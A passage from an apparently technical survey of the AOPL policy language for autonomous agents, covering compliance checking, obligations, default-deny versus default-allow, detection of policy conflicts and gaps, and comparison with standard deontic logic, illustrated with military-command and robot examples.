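A careless ranking can also hide a conflict. Suppose two people edit the officer policy. One states that the colonel rule takes priority over the officer rule, and the other adds the opposite statement without removing the first. For a colonel who has authorized the mission, the translation gives both `ab(d1)` and `ab(d2)`, so neither rule applies. The program has one answer set, which contains no verdict on whether the colonel may take command. The policy therefore counts as categorical, even though its two editors disagree about this case.

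### How the past enters the present state

The translation uses the policy and one state, and nothing about how that state came about. The officer rule therefore relies on the fluent `authorized(c,m)` to carry the past into the present, and the description of the world has to maintain that fluent with a law such as

    authorize_comm(C,M) causes authorized(C,M)

If a captain authorizes a mission on Monday and tries to take command on Thursday, the solver finds the fact `authorized` in Thursday's state and derives the prohibition without needing Monday's log.

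Two histories that end in the same state therefore always get the same verdicts, so an author must decide in advance which parts of the past matter and provide a fluent for each. A fluent `authorized(m)` would record that somebody had authorized the mission but not who, so the author could not write the officer rule. A rule that no officer may command more than two missions in a month would require the state to include a count. A time limit, such as the ten minutes in the example of Alice and the classified file, would need fluents that track how long ago the notice went out.

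Inclezan treats "colonel" as a fixed category, so the encoding cannot represent a promotion to colonel. If rank were a fluent instead, a captain who authorized a mission on Monday and became a colonel on Tuesday could take command on Wednesday, because the colonel rule depends on the officer's current rank, not the rank held when authorizing the mission. An army might or might not want to allow this. The English rule leaves the question open, but the choice of fluents settles it. Making the rule depend on rank at the time of authorization would require another fluent, perhaps `authorized_as_colonel(C,M)`.

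Storing history this way makes states larger. In an army with 10,000 officer-mission pairs, `authorized(C,M)` stands for 10,000 separate facts, each either true or false. Checking one state is still easy because the solver receives only that state's facts. Checking that a policy is consistent takes much more work because the definition covers every state those facts can form.

### What AOPL leaves out

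AOPL has no built-in link between "forbidden" and "obliged not to". Suppose Inclezan's rule about superiors' orders is added to the officer policy. A captain authorizes a mission, and a superior then orders the captain to command it. The officer rule gives `-permitted(assume_comm(c,m))` and the new rule gives `obl(assume_comm(c,m))`. A person would see a contradiction, since the captain will break a rule whatever happens, but the solver treats the two predicates as unrelated and returns one answer set containing both statements. The policy therefore passes the tests for consistency and categoricity.

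Tummala and Inclezan's two extra rules make the link explicit:

    ¬permitted(e) if obl(¬e)
    obl(¬e) if ¬permitted(e)

Each rule has the other's conclusion as its condition. This apparent circularity is harmless because an answer set contains only what the rules force into it, and two rules whose only support is each other add nothing to it.

The link exposes the conflict when a strict policy permits an action that the agent is also obliged not to do, because the program then derives both `permitted(e)` and `-permitted(e)` and has no answer set. It does not expose the conflict in the captain's case. There, the program now also derives an obligation to refrain from taking command from the prohibition, so the answer set contains both `obl(assume_comm(c,m))` and `obl(¬assume_comm(c,m))`. These still do not contradict each other in AOPL, because the formal opposite of an obligation to act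 is a dispensation from acting, not an obligation to refrain.

Meyer and Inclezan take a more direct approach in their agent architecture. They add constraints that eliminate any answer set in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent has permission to do something and an obligation not to. On their own, these constraints would be too harsh. A general permission with a duty to refrain in special circumstances is a perfectly sensible policy, but when those circumstances arose it would have no answer set. Meyer and Inclezan therefore change the translation of defaults too, so that a defeasible permission also gives way to an obligation to refrain:

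    permitted(e) :- cond, not ab(d), not -permitted(e), not obl(neg(e)).

Here `neg(e)` is the program's notation for ¬e. Likewise, a defeasible prohibition now gives way to an obligation to act.

This settles the captain's case, though perhaps not in the way the army would want. The rule about orders is strict and the officer rule is defeasible, so the obligation cancels the prohibition and the captain has to take command. Separation of duty stops applying whenever a superior gives the order, even though nobody decided that orders should outrank it. This happens because one author wrote "normally" and another did not, which is a good reason to show such conflicts to the policy's authors, as Inclezan's later software does, before any program resolves them.

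AOPL's preferences apply only between defeasible rules, because a strict rule that gave way to another rule would have an exception and would no longer be strict. Preferences therefore cannot resolve a conflict between two strict rules, such as the observer rule and a strict permission for generals. A policy writer who wants the observer rule to prevail can make the generals' permission defeasible or restrict it to generals who are not observers.

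If the permission should take precedence, the policy writer can add the exception to the ban, so that it covers only observers who are not generals. The writer can also make the ban defeasible. The generals' permission is strict, so it would then override the ban without any ranking. But any other strict permission to authorize missions would override the ban too, and a defeasible permission without a ranking would make the policy ambiguous.

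Preferences also cannot be conditional. An author cannot state that the colonel rule takes priority in wartime and the officer rule in peacetime, because `prefer(d2, d1)` holds in every state or in none. The author has to drop the general preference and write the conditions into the rules instead. For example, one colonel rule could apply only in wartime and take priority over the officer rule, and another could apply only in peacetime and have lower priority than the officer rule.

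## Deciding whether an action complies with a policy

An auditor reviewing a captain's decision to take command needs a verdict on that one event. So does a program that has to approve the decision beforehand. AOPL bases the verdict on what the translated policy, together with the facts of the current state, entails. As Inclezan restates Gelfond and Lobo's definitions, an elementary action *e* is

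- *strongly compliant* if the program entails `permitted(e)`,
- *weakly compliant* if the program does not entail `-permitted(e)`,
- *non-compliant* if the program entails `-permitted(e)`.

Inclezan adds that *e* is *underspecified* if no answer set contains either `permitted(e)` or `-permitted(e)`.

These classes overlap. An action is weakly compliant if the policy does not provably forbid it, so weakly compliant actions include those with explicit permission. If the policy is consistent, strong compliance implies weak compliance. Suppose `permitted(e)` is in every answer set. No answer set contains a contradiction, so `-permitted(e)` is in none of them, and the program does not entail `-permitted(e)`.

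The proof requires at least one answer set. The theorem fails for inconsistent policies, although Inclezan calls it vacuously true for them. A program with no answer sets entails everything, because there is no answer set from which a conclusion could be missing. Every action is then both strongly compliant and non-compliant, and none is weakly compliant, so a checker that doesn't handle this case could approve any action.

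### Running the tests

An ASP solver can carry out the tests with constraints, the rules that eliminate answer sets:

1. Write down the facts of the state, add the translated policy and run the solver. If there is no answer set, stop and report that the policy is inconsistent in this state.
2. Add the constraint `:- permitted(e).`, which eliminates every answer set containing the permission. If none is left, *e* is strongly compliant.
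3. Replace that constraint with `:- -permitted(e).` and run the solver again. If no answer set is left, *e* is non-compliant.
4. If neither test succeeded, add both constraints together. If an answer set is left, *e* is underspecified. Otherwise the policy is ambiguous about *e*, with some answer sets permitting it and others forbidding it.

Step 4 is Inclezan's test for underspecification. It checks whether any answer set lacks a verdict, but the definition requires all of them to lack one. The test and the definition agree as long as rule conditions do not mention permissions or obligations, which Inclezan assumes. Suppose instead that officers who have permission to command a mission may read its file, and the policy is ambiguous about whether a colonel may command the mission. Reading the file is then permitted in one answer set and has no verdict in the other, so step 4 wrongly reports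 it as underspecified.

Here are the results for four officers who want to take command of a mission, using the version of the officer policy in which the colonel rule has priority:

| Officer | Entails `permitted`? | Entails `-permitted`? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel who authorized the mission | yes | no | strongly compliant |
| Colonel who did not | yes | no | strongly compliant |
| Captain who authorized the mission | no | yes | non-compliant |
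| Captain who did not | no | no | underspecified, so weakly compliant |

Neither rule applies to the last captain, so the only answer set contains no verdict on taking command. This answer set satisfies both constraints, and step 4 gives "underspecified".

Without the preference, the policy is ambiguous about the colonel who authorized the mission. The program then does not entail the prohibition, so taking command is weakly compliant by the definition above. Tummala and Inclezan instead take "does not entail" to mean that the conclusion is absent from every answer set, so they place this colonel in no class. The two readings agree for categorical policies, the only ones their framework handles. The choice matters for other policies, such as this one, because a checker that accepts every weakly compliant action under the usual reading will let the colonel take command while the conflict is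 unresolved.

### Obligations

Obligations need a different test, because an agent can break one by doing nothing. Let *a* be the set of elementary actions that the agent performs in the current state. The event complies with the policy's obligations if

- *a* contains every action *e* for which the program entails `obl(e)`, and
- *a* contains no action *e* for which the program entails `obl(¬e)`.

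This test has only two results, compliant and non-compliant. Under it, an agent with no obligation concerning an action is free to perform it or not, and a dispensation has the same effect as having no obligation.

Suppose a superior orders a captain to command a mission, under the rule that Inclezan added to the officer policy. The captain complies by taking command, whether alone or along with other actions. Doing anything else, or doing nothing, is a violation. The test does not allow for delay, so if the captain needs three steps to reach headquarters before taking command, each step counts as a violation.

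The rule also keeps requiring the captain to assume command after the captain has done so, because the fluent "ordered by superior" stays true by inertia. Adding the condition that the officer does not yet command the mission prevents this.

An event is strongly compliant with a whole policy if it is strongly compliant with the authorizations and complies with the obligations. Weak compliance works the same way. A checker has to run both tests. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) gives an example in which a mining robot has to collect gold, silver and iron in that order. The policy obliges it not to collect silver until it has gold, and not to collect iron until it has silver. Neither rule is an authorization, so the authorization test classifies collecting silver first as underspecified, and only the obligation test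 detects the violation.

Some states leave the agent no way to pass both tests, such as when the policy requires an action that it also forbids.

### Several actions at once

A colonel who is also a military observer might take command of one mission, which the policy permits, and in the same step authorize another, which it forbids. Is this compound action non-compliant?

Meyer and Inclezan define a compound action as non-compliant if any part of it is forbidden, so the colonel's compound action is non-compliant. Inclezan's later definition and the one Tummala and Inclezan use both require every part to be forbidden. Because the colonel's action has one permitted part and one forbidden part, it is neither non-compliant nor weakly compliant under the later definitions, and so belongs to no class.

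The definitions give different results for other mixtures too. In this table, "uncovered" means that the policy neither permits nor forbids the part:

| Two parts | Meyer and Inclezan | Inclezan | Tummala and Inclezan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both permitted | strong | strong and weak | strong |
| One permitted, one uncovered | weak | weak | no class |
| Both uncovered | weak | weak | underspecified |
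| One forbidden, one not | non-compliant | no class | no class |
| Both forbidden | non-compliant | non-compliant | non-compliant |

The version that requires every part to be forbidden is most likely the one Gelfond and Lobo published in 2008. Inclezan gives it with the definition numbers from the 2008 paper, and so do Glaze and Inclezan. Meyer and Inclezan label their definition "adapted".

The original wording has some odd consequences. An agent can keep a forbidden action from counting as non-compliant by doing something harmless at the same time. Doing nothing, which is the empty compound action, counts as both strongly compliant and non-compliant, because an action with no parts trivially meets both the condition that all its parts are permitted and the condition that all its parts are forbidden.

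Neither problem affects a checker that approves only weakly compliant events, because a single forbidden part makes an event fail that test. But a checker that blocks only events in the non-compliant class will let the colonel authorize the second mission. Meyer and Inclezan's definition is safer here because a programmer who writes "block if non-compliant" gets the behavior they would expect.

All of these definitions judge a compound action by its parts, and sometimes the danger lies in the combination. An astronaut may open the inner door of an airlock or the outer door, but not both at once. An AOPL author can express this with a rule whose condition mentions an action:

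    ¬permitted(open_inner) if open_outer

As with the rule about the forklift's horn, the solver needs the agent's actions as well as the state. Without the actions, the condition never holds and the checker approves both doors.

### Actions that the rules do not cover

A checker must still handle the case of the captain who did not authorize the mission. The rules do not settle whether this captain may command it, and their author's intent is not obvious. The officer rule forbids officers to command missions that they authorized, and this ban would be odd if officers could not normally command missions. So the author probably assumed that this captain could take command.

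In one of Meyer and Inclezan's examples, a gap in the rules suggests the opposite. Alice may greet Bob if he is not busy, or if he is busy and she has knocked. If Bob is busy and Alice has not knocked, neither permission applies, so greeting him is underspecified. But most people would understand from these rules that Alice should knock first. The program produces the same result for Alice as for the captain, an answer set with no verdict, so no automatic treatment of gaps can match the policy author's intention in both cases.

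Security engineers usually choose *default-deny*, their name for the closed-world assumption about permissions. A checker can implement it by approving only strongly compliant actions. The policy then doesn't need a default prohibition or the preferences that one would require, and the checker can log whether it refused an action because of a prohibition or because of a gap in the policy.

Default-deny requires the policy's author to think of every harmless or useful action in advance. A care robot might be unable to call an ambulance because nobody wrote a rule allowing it to make phone calls. But people tend to discover missing permissions quickly, because someone cannot do their job and complains.

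Under the opposite assumption, *default-allow*, the checker approves every weakly compliant action. The agent can then act in situations that the author did not foresee, which is useful when inaction is dangerous. But nobody complains about a missing prohibition, so it may go unnoticed until the agent does damage. If engineers fit the robot with a new tool, default-allow also permits every use of that tool until someone writes rules about it.

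AOPL keeps "underspecified" as a third result and leaves the decision to its users, who could, for example, have the checker ask a person. This approach is the most faithful to the policy because it adds no permission or prohibition. But asking a person is slow, and if the policy covers only a small part of what the agent does, the person will get many questions about trivial actions and may start approving them without looking.

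A planning program can use the third result without asking anyone, by preferring explicitly permitted actions and falling back on underspecified ones. Inclezan warns that such an agent may never choose a good action that the policy's author forgot to mention.

A policy does not need the same default for every action. An army could forbid taking command unless a rule permits it, and allow filing reports unless a rule forbids it. In AOPL, the first default is a defeasible prohibition on taking command, with an empty condition. The policy writer would then add a permission for captains who did not authorize the mission, and rank both this permission and the colonel rule above the default. This takes more work than using a single default, but the person doing it knows what the army needs.

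### Checking a whole history

A log of the agent's behavior is a *path*, which alternates between states and actions. *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Inclezan, Harders and Tummala) reports that Gelfond and Lobo call a path strongly compliant if every event in it is strongly compliant, and weakly compliant if every event is weakly compliant.

Their example is an agent that wants to get from room 1 to room 3. One route takes four steps, all explicitly permitted, so it is strongly compliant. Another four-step route includes one underspecified step, which makes the route only weakly compliant. A two-step route through room 2 is also weakly compliant. The last route contains a forbidden step along with others that are not, and Inclezan and colleagues say the original definitions have no label for it.

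Meyer and Inclezan add two fluents to the description of the world. The first is true while the history so far is strongly compliant, and the second while it is at least weakly compliant. An action without explicit permission makes the first fluent false, and a forbidden action makes the second false. No later action can make either true again, so the history is only as compliant as its worst event. An auditor can check the two fluents at the end without going back through the log.

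An auditor needs a permanent record of violations, but if an agent planned with that record, a single violation would prevent it from ever again achieving a goal that requires compliance, however well it behaved afterwards. Meyer and Inclezan therefore treat past actions as compliant when the agent plans its next ones, and describe this as "turning a new leaf".

Policies can also change partway through a history. Glaze and Inclezan consider a robot whose controller can switch it to less cautious settings, some of which have their own rules. They judge each past action by the settings in force when the robot performed it, because new laws do not normally apply retrospectively. An auditor who follows the same principle has to keep every old version of the policy and the dates it was in force.

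The 2008 definition of compliance for paths covers only authorizations, but Inclezan and colleagues note that it extends to obligations in a similar way. Suppose the mining robot collects silver, then iron, then gold. Collecting silver violates the rule about silver, because the robot has no gold. Collecting iron violates nothing, because the rule about iron only requires the robot to have silver. Under the English version of the rule, the robot also collected iron too early, because it should have collected gold first. The history fails the test either way, but an auditor who counts violations of the formal rules will find one, while a reader of the English rule might find two.

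The test examines each event separately, so it also misses wrongdoing that lies in a pattern of events. For example, a captain who takes command of a mission and only then authorizes it performs two underspecified actions, so the history is weakly compliant.

### How much computation the tests need

Under Inclezan's restriction that conditions do not mention permissions or obligations, checking one action in one state is easy. The state alone then settles which conditions hold, so a program can find the verdict on *e* without searching for answer sets:

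1. Discard every rule whose condition is false, and every defeasible rule that ranks below a rule whose condition is true.
2. If any strict rules about *e* are left, they decide. If they disagree, the policy is inconsistent.
3. Otherwise, look at the defeasible rules about *e*. If they agree, they decide, and if they disagree, the policy is ambiguous about *e*. If there are none, *e* is underspecified.

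This takes time proportional to the length of the policy. Unresolved conflicts still multiply the answer sets, but the program never has to list them. To confirm that the whole program has an answer set, it must also check for disagreements between strict rules about other actions, which takes one more pass through the rules.

Deciding compliance can be much harder when conditions mention permissions. For example, a policy can encode a puzzle with many yes-or-no choices and a list of disallowed combinations. Each choice corresponds to an action about which the policy is ambiguous, so the answer sets cover every way of making the choices. For each disallowed combination, a strict rule forbids launching a drone if that combination occurs. Launching the drone is then weakly compliant exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

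This puzzle is the *satisfiability problem*, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A solution can be checked quickly, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Testing for weak compliance is therefore NP-complete, since a single answer set without the prohibition proves weak compliance. Testing for strong compliance, non-compliance or underspecification is coNP-complete, which means that a single counterexample, here one answer set, is enough to show that the answer is "no". The construction relies on many unresolved conflicts, so this difficulty should not arise in a carefully ranked policy.

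These results apply only after the solver has replaced the variables in the rules with names, which can itself take a lot of computation. A rule with four variables that each range over 200 names produces 1.6 billion copies. When the question concerns one officer and one mission, an engineer can reduce that number by filling in those two names first.

Checking a history takes one test per event, so the time needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the log. Proving a policy consistent is harder because it involves every state, and 30 true-or-false fluents allow about a billion states. Even under Inclezan's restriction, this problem is coNP-complete if the description of the world includes laws that relate fluents to each other. An engineer may therefore be able to check each action as it comes up but not rule out a contradiction in some state the agent has not yet reached.

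## Finding contradictions and gaps in a policy

When two strict rules clash, an ASP solver outputs only that the program has no answer set. The engineer knows that some permission and some prohibition both apply, but not which ones. Rereading the policy is enough to find them if it has three rules, but not if it has three hundred. Inclezan's 2023 framework is a set of ASP programs that find the English sentences responsible and the facts that brought them into conflict.

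The framework is for policies as their authors first wrote them. People write "is not allowed to" and "is allowed to" without adding "normally", so a literal translation of the officer policy makes every rule strict. The officer and colonel rules then contradict each other, and the programs show the author this contradiction instead of resolving it.

### Turning rules into data

Every rule first gets a label, including the strict rules, which have none in the original AOPL. The next step is *reification*, which turns each rule into an object that other rules can describe. For a commander c and a mission m, the officer rule becomes a list of facts:

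    rule(r1).
    type(r1, strict).
    head(r1, neg(permitted(assume_comm(c,m)))).
    mbr(b(r1), authorized(c,m)).
    text(r1, "An officer may not command a mission that the same officer authorized.").

The `head` fact gives the rule's conclusion, and `mbr`, short for "member", gives one condition from its body, `b(r1)`. The `text` fact links the rule to the sentence it came from.

A short list of general rules, the same for every policy, then determines which policy rules apply. Here are two of them:

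    holds(R) :- type(R, strict), holds(b(R)).
    holds(H) :- holds(R), head(R, H).

The first means that a strict rule applies if its body holds, and the second means that the conclusion holds if the rule applies. A body holds when all its conditions do, which the program checks by counting them. A defeasible rule applies only if its body holds, the opposite conclusion is absent, and no preferred rule has cancelled the rule.

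Reification lets an engineer inspect a contradiction. In the ordinary translation, `permitted(e)` and `-permitted(e)` cannot be in the same answer set. In the reified version they become `holds(permitted(e))` and `holds(neg(permitted(e)))`, which the solver treats as two unrelated facts. The program therefore keeps its answer set, and the engineer can look there for the cause of the contradiction.

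Inclezan states that the answer sets of the two translations correspond one to one. This can only be true of consistent policies, because an inconsistent policy has no answer set in the ordinary translation and at least one in the reified version. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) similarly divide rules into parts to identify which rule an agent has broken.

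### A test for each fault

Once the rules are data, the test for inconsistency is a search for two rules that apply and disagree. Slightly simplified, it is

    inconsistency(E,P,N) :-
        holds(P), head(P, permitted(E)),
        holds(N), head(N, neg(permitted(E))).

Here P is a rule that permits action E, and N is a rule that forbids it. For a colonel who has authorized a mission, the test finds the colonel rule and the officer rule, and a second step looks up their sentences. Further rules list the facts behind the permission and the prohibition: `colonel(c)` and `authorized(c,m)`, respectively. The policy's author can then see that the policy needs an exception, and for whom.

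Underspecification needs a different explanation, because no rule caused it. The program first checks whether the policy has any authorization rule about the action. If there is none, as with filing reports in the officer policy, the program tells the author so. Otherwise, it lists the conditions that stop each rule from applying. For a captain who did not authorize the mission, it lists `authorized(c,m)` under the officer rule and `colonel(c)` under the colonel rule. The author can then see that they forgot to cover officers below colonel who did not authorize the mission.

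In the officer policy with two opposite preferences, each rule cancels the other for a colonel who authorized the mission, so the policy gives no verdict. This is a counterexample to Inclezan's argument that a preference can never be the reason for a gap, since one rule can cancel another only where the policy also gives a verdict. Because the conditions of both rules hold, the program has no missing condition to list and would report the gap without explaining it. A separate check for circular preferences would solve this.

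To explain why an action is ambiguous, the program looks for a defeasible permission and a defeasible prohibition whose conditions hold and which no preference cancels. The engineer must establish that the action is ambiguous before running this search, because the search can also report conflicts that a strict rule resolves. Suppose generals normally may authorize missions, officers on leave normally may not, and a general on leave is also a military observer. The strict rule about observers determines whether the general may authorize a mission, but the search would still report the two defeasible rules as a conflict.

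The same methods work for obligations. An order to take command and a dispensation from taking command contradict each other, just as a permission and a prohibition do. Two obligations can also conflict without a logical contradiction. If one superior orders a captain to take command and another orders the captain not to, a policy that enforces both orders entails `obl(e)` and `obl(¬e)`. The captain then violates the policy whether or not they take command. Inclezan calls this a *conflicting* obligation policy and tests for it separately.

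That test considers one action at a time, so it misses some impossible demands. Suppose a captain is ordered to assume command of two missions in the same step, but an officer can physically take on only one. The captain could meet either obligation but not both. The test misses this conflict because it does not use the description of what officers can do.

None of the tests can show whether a contradiction or gap is a mistake or a deliberate choice. A policy about command need not mention lunch, but a search for gaps across every action would report lunch as underspecified, so someone has to choose which actions and states to check. Inclezan gives the programs for this work but reports no trial on a large policy, and leaves building a convenient tool for policy authors to future work.

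### An order to do what the policy forbids

The rule that an officer must command a mission if a superior orders it creates a conflict between an authorization and an obligation. Inclezan calls this a *modality conflict*, a term taken from work that Craven, Lobo and others published in 2009. An earlier paper, Lupu and Sloman's *Conflict analysis for management policies*, gives the example of an obligation to do something that an authorization policy forbids.

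A policy can pass the tests for consistency and categoricity and still leave an agent no way to comply. Suppose a captain authorizes a mission and is then ordered to command it. The captain violates the policy's authorizations by taking command and its obligations by refusing.

Inclezan grades clashes of this kind by how urgently the author should look at them:

1. The policy requires an action that it forbids.
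2. The policy permits an action but requires the agent not to do it.
3. The policy requires an action that it neither permits nor forbids.

Grade 2 is less urgent because the agent can comply by not taking the action. The combination may even be intentional, as when a colonel has a general permission to take command but a duty not to do so while on medical leave. At grade 3 the agent can do what the policy requires without breaking a prohibition, but the policy's author may have forgotten to include a permission.

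In the version of the officer policy that gives priority to the colonel rule, an order to take command has these results:

| Officer who receives the order | Verdict of the authorizations | Clash |
|---|---|---|
| Captain who authorized the mission | forbidden | grade 1 |
| Captain who did not | none | grade 3 |
| Colonel | permitted | none |

For the first captain, the program reports the sentence about superiors' orders and the sentence that bars officers from commanding missions they authorized. For the second captain, it reports only one sentence. The published rule for grade 3 needs a small correction before it will run, because its output includes a second policy rule that none of its conditions identifies.

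The grade 3 result shows that the policy has a gap even for a routine order. A captain with no part in the authorization must obey, but nothing in the policy permits this captain to command. A checker that approves only explicitly permitted actions would block every such order.

The author can repair the first captain's case in several ways. Adding the condition `¬authorized(C,M)` to the rule about orders preserves separation of duty, because an order no longer binds an officer who authorized the mission. If orders should prevail, the author can add

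    permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if ordered_by_superior(C,M)

This strict permission overrides the officer rule if that rule is defeasible. It also closes the gap for the second captain. But it lets a superior set aside separation of duty by giving an order, which the officer rule may have been meant to prevent. The programs report the conflict, and the author makes this choice.

### Letting the obligation win

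Meyer and Inclezan's agent architecture, APIA, resolves some of these conflicts automatically by letting an obligation cancel a defeasible prohibition. When a superior orders the captain who authorized the mission to take command of it, the order cancels the officer rule's ban on doing so. But no rule then permits the captain to take command, so the action is underspecified, and APIA has turned a grade 1 clash into a grade 3 clash.

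How much this matters depends on the agent's settings. An agent that accepts underspecified actions will take command, as it is obliged to, but one that insists on explicit permission will not, so it still has no acceptable option. Meyer and Inclezan say that an agent obliged to act must have permission to act, but their constraints only rule out a prohibition on the same action. A rule that derives a permission from every obligation would express the full requirement.

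If the officer rule is strict, nothing can cancel it, and the program derives both the prohibition and the obligation. A constraint then eliminates the answer set:

    :- agent_action(A), obl(A,I), -permitted(A,I).

The letter *I* stands for the time step. An answer set in APIA describes a whole course of events, so a clash at one step rules out the entire answer set. If the order arrives after the captain has authorized the mission, the program has no answer set and the agent cannot plan anything, even actions unrelated to the mission. If the clash is in the future and avoidable, the solver discards only the plans that lead to it. For example, an agent that expected the order could let someone else authorize the mission.

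This table compares the treatments when the rule about orders is strict:

| Treatment | Officer rule defeasible | Officer rule strict |
|---|---|---|
| Original AOPL | obligation and prohibition both remain | obligation and prohibition both remain |
| Inclezan | reports a grade 1 clash | reports a grade 1 clash |
| Meyer and Inclezan | obligation remains, taking command is underspecified | no answer set |

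APIA also lets a prohibition cancel a defeasible obligation. If the rule about orders and the prohibition are both defeasible, each holds unless the other prevails, so the program has two answer sets. The captain is obligated to take command in one and forbidden to in the other. A preference might not be able to settle this, since Tummala and Inclezan describe AOPL's preferences as ranking authorizations against each other or obligations against each other.

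APIA's approach suits an agent that has to act before anyone can revise its policy, provided that obligations should outrank ordinary prohibitions. Reporting the conflict is safer while the policy is still a draft. A policy's author can also use both, revising the policy from the reports before deployment and leaving the agent to repair any conflicts that the tests missed. In that case the agent should log each repair, because otherwise the author may never learn that an obligation cancelled a prohibition.

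### Searching for events that lead to a fault

Inclezan's tests start from a state that someone supplies, so a policy author who never tests the case of a colonel who has authorized a mission will not see the contradiction. An engineer could instead have the solver try every possible combination of fluents. But some of the faults it found might occur only in states that never arise in practice, and the author would waste time on them.

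Craven and colleagues search instead for a sequence of events that leads to a fault. In one of their examples, a hospital lets a patient's primary carer read the patient's record but bars nurses in training from reading it. The rules conflict if a trainee is a primary carer. If the hospital's system never assigns trainees to that role, the conflict cannot arise, but an analyst cannot tell this from the two rules alone.

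They describe the world in the *event calculus*, a logic in which events make fluents true or false at particular times. A fluent is true at a given time if it was true at the start or an event made it true, and no event has made it false since. The policy uses two separate words, `permitted` and `denied`, for its verdicts, so a request can receive both without a logical contradiction, much as in Inclezan's reified programs.

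Each obligation has a period in which the agent must meet it. A modality conflict occurs if the policy denies the action throughout that period and nobody revokes the obligation. For example, a captain ordered to take command by evening has no such conflict if a ban on doing so ends at noon. Craven and colleagues describe the conflict as an obligation to do something that is never permitted during the period, but their formula requires an explicit denial. Under the formula, an obligation to do something that the policy neither permits nor denies is not a conflict.

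They find faults by *abduction*, which is reasoning from an outcome to assumptions that would explain it. The program starts from the fault, such as a request that the policy both permits and denies, and finds rules that could produce the two verdicts. It replaces the verdicts with the conditions of those rules, then does the same for the conditions, until only certain kinds of assumption remain, mainly facts about the initial state, requests, and events outside the policy's control. The program checks each new assumption against the others and drops any contradictory combination.

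The team tested a prototype on rules for a business meeting. The chair may appoint people as ordinary attenders or meeting administrators, but nobody may be both. The program found that if Emil is the chair and Morris is already an administrator, the policy both permits and denies Emil's request to make Morris an ordinary attender. In the officer policy, the same method would trace the captain's dilemma to two earlier events, the captain's authorization of the mission and the superior's order.

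The results depend on how the system handles requests. In another example, a doctor may cut an anaesthetized patient but may not cut a patient whose condition is not serious, so the rules conflict when an anaesthetized patient has a minor complaint. Craven and colleagues add a rule that permits the anaesthetist to drug patients in serious condition, and point out that the conflict may then never arise.

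This is true only under default-deny. The framework also offers a default-allow setting, under which nothing stops the anaesthetist from drugging a patient with a minor complaint, so the conflict can occur. The analysis also assumes that people cannot act without the system's approval, which is realistic for opening a file on a server but much less so for giving an injection. AOPL keeps forbidden actions in the transition diagram, so a similar search in AOPL could include sequences in which someone breaks a rule.

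### What a clean result proves

If Inclezan's tests find no fault, that result covers only the actions and states the engineer tested. It also holds only if the state is complete and rule conditions do not mention permissions or obligations. Inclezan adopts the second restriction because explaining a fault would otherwise require tracing it through other verdicts, which may themselves be ambiguous.

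When Craven and colleagues' method searches for a conflict and finds none, this proves that no sequence of events in the model leads to that kind of conflict for the subject, target and action in question. They prove that the search always ends if the model has finitely many subjects, targets, actions and fluents and the rules meet some further conditions. It can still take a very long time, because the method can express problems at least as hard as the satisfiability problem. The prototype also needs a maximum time, which was 15 steps in the meeting test. In principle, it could miss a conflict that takes longer to develop, although the team reports that this limit did not affect any result it examined.

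Their rules can mention other permissions. For example, a rule can let project partners who may read a meeting's agenda also read related documents in the 24 hours before the meeting. The main restriction is that verdicts at the same moment must not depend on each other circularly. This excludes a policy that permits an action unless it is denied and denies it unless it is permitted, the kind of circularity that causes ambiguity in AOPL. Once the initial facts and events are fixed, every policy therefore has exactly one model, and a conflict appears in that model as two verdicts on the same request.

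Because the language has no defeasible rules or preferences, policy authors have to write exceptions into the rules themselves. Craven later acknowledged in *Policies, Norms and Actions* that this work did not clearly separate the policy's own rules from the rules about which policy overrides which. As a result, it was often unclear how to express defaults and exceptions. AOPL is easier to use in this respect, because an author can add a preference between two rules without rewriting either.

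Both methods depend on an accurate description of the world. If the engineer forgets that a colonel can also be a military observer, neither method will check that combination. The methods differ when the engineer knows that a fact is missing. Craven and colleagues' search can try either value for an unknown fact about the initial state, so it may find conflicts that depend on a situation that never existed. Inclezan's tests need a value for every fluent, so the engineer has to guess, and a wrong guess can hide a conflict.

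Another option is to have a separate verdict for missing information. *Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (2026) does this for ODRL, a language for stating how people may use data and other digital content. The verdict on two constraints can be "conflict", "compatible" or "unknown". It is "unknown" when the available knowledge does not settle whether they conflict, so a conflict may go unnoticed until the policy is in use.

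*Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) examines which properties a policy guarantees however pending decisions turn out. Suppose a captain who authorized a mission is waiting to hear about a promotion to colonel. Whether the captain may command the mission depends on the promotion, but if the captain is also a military observer, the ban on authorizing further missions applies either way. An engineer using AOPL could find such guarantees by running the tests once for every combination of the missing facts, though each additional missing fact can double the number of runs.

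## Other logics of permission, prohibition and obligation

An AOPL policy can require an action and forbid it in the same state without logical contradiction, because `permitted` and `obl` are unrelated predicates. Logicians had been linking permission and obligation for decades before AOPL. Their various links lead to different results when rules conflict, leave gaps or are broken.

### Standard deontic logic

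Scholars in the Islamic world were comparing obligation with necessity, and permission with possibility, by the tenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). In 1951 the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright turned the comparison into a symbolic logic, which later logicians tidied up into *standard deontic logic*. It has one basic operator, O, meaning "it is obligatory that", and defines the rest:

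    P p  =  ¬O¬p     (permitted: not obligatory that not p)
    F p  =  O¬p      (forbidden: obligatory that not p)

The operator gets its meaning from *possible worlds*, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Some of these worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in our world is true in them. A sentence is obligatory if it is true in all acceptable worlds, permitted if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none. For example, if a captain has authorized a mission, there is no acceptable world in which that captain commands it.

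Under these definitions everything is either permitted or forbidden. The officer policy has no verdict on whether the captain who did not authorize the mission may take command. In standard deontic logic, the rules may be too few to work out the answer, but the captain is still either permitted or forbidden to take command, and further rules would reveal which. In AOPL, there is no underlying answer to reveal when the policy gives no verdict.

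The logic also handles conflicts badly. If a superior orders the first captain to take command, then in every acceptable world the captain must both command the mission and not command it. An axiom guarantees at least one acceptable world, so the rules contradict each other.

Dropping that axiom does not help. If no world is acceptable, then every sentence is trivially true in all acceptable worlds, so the captain is obliged to desert and also obliged not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that a single dilemma has this effect in every logic of the same family. In AOPL, the conflict affects only the captain's two statements, and the verdicts on all the other officers stand.

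### Verdicts on actions

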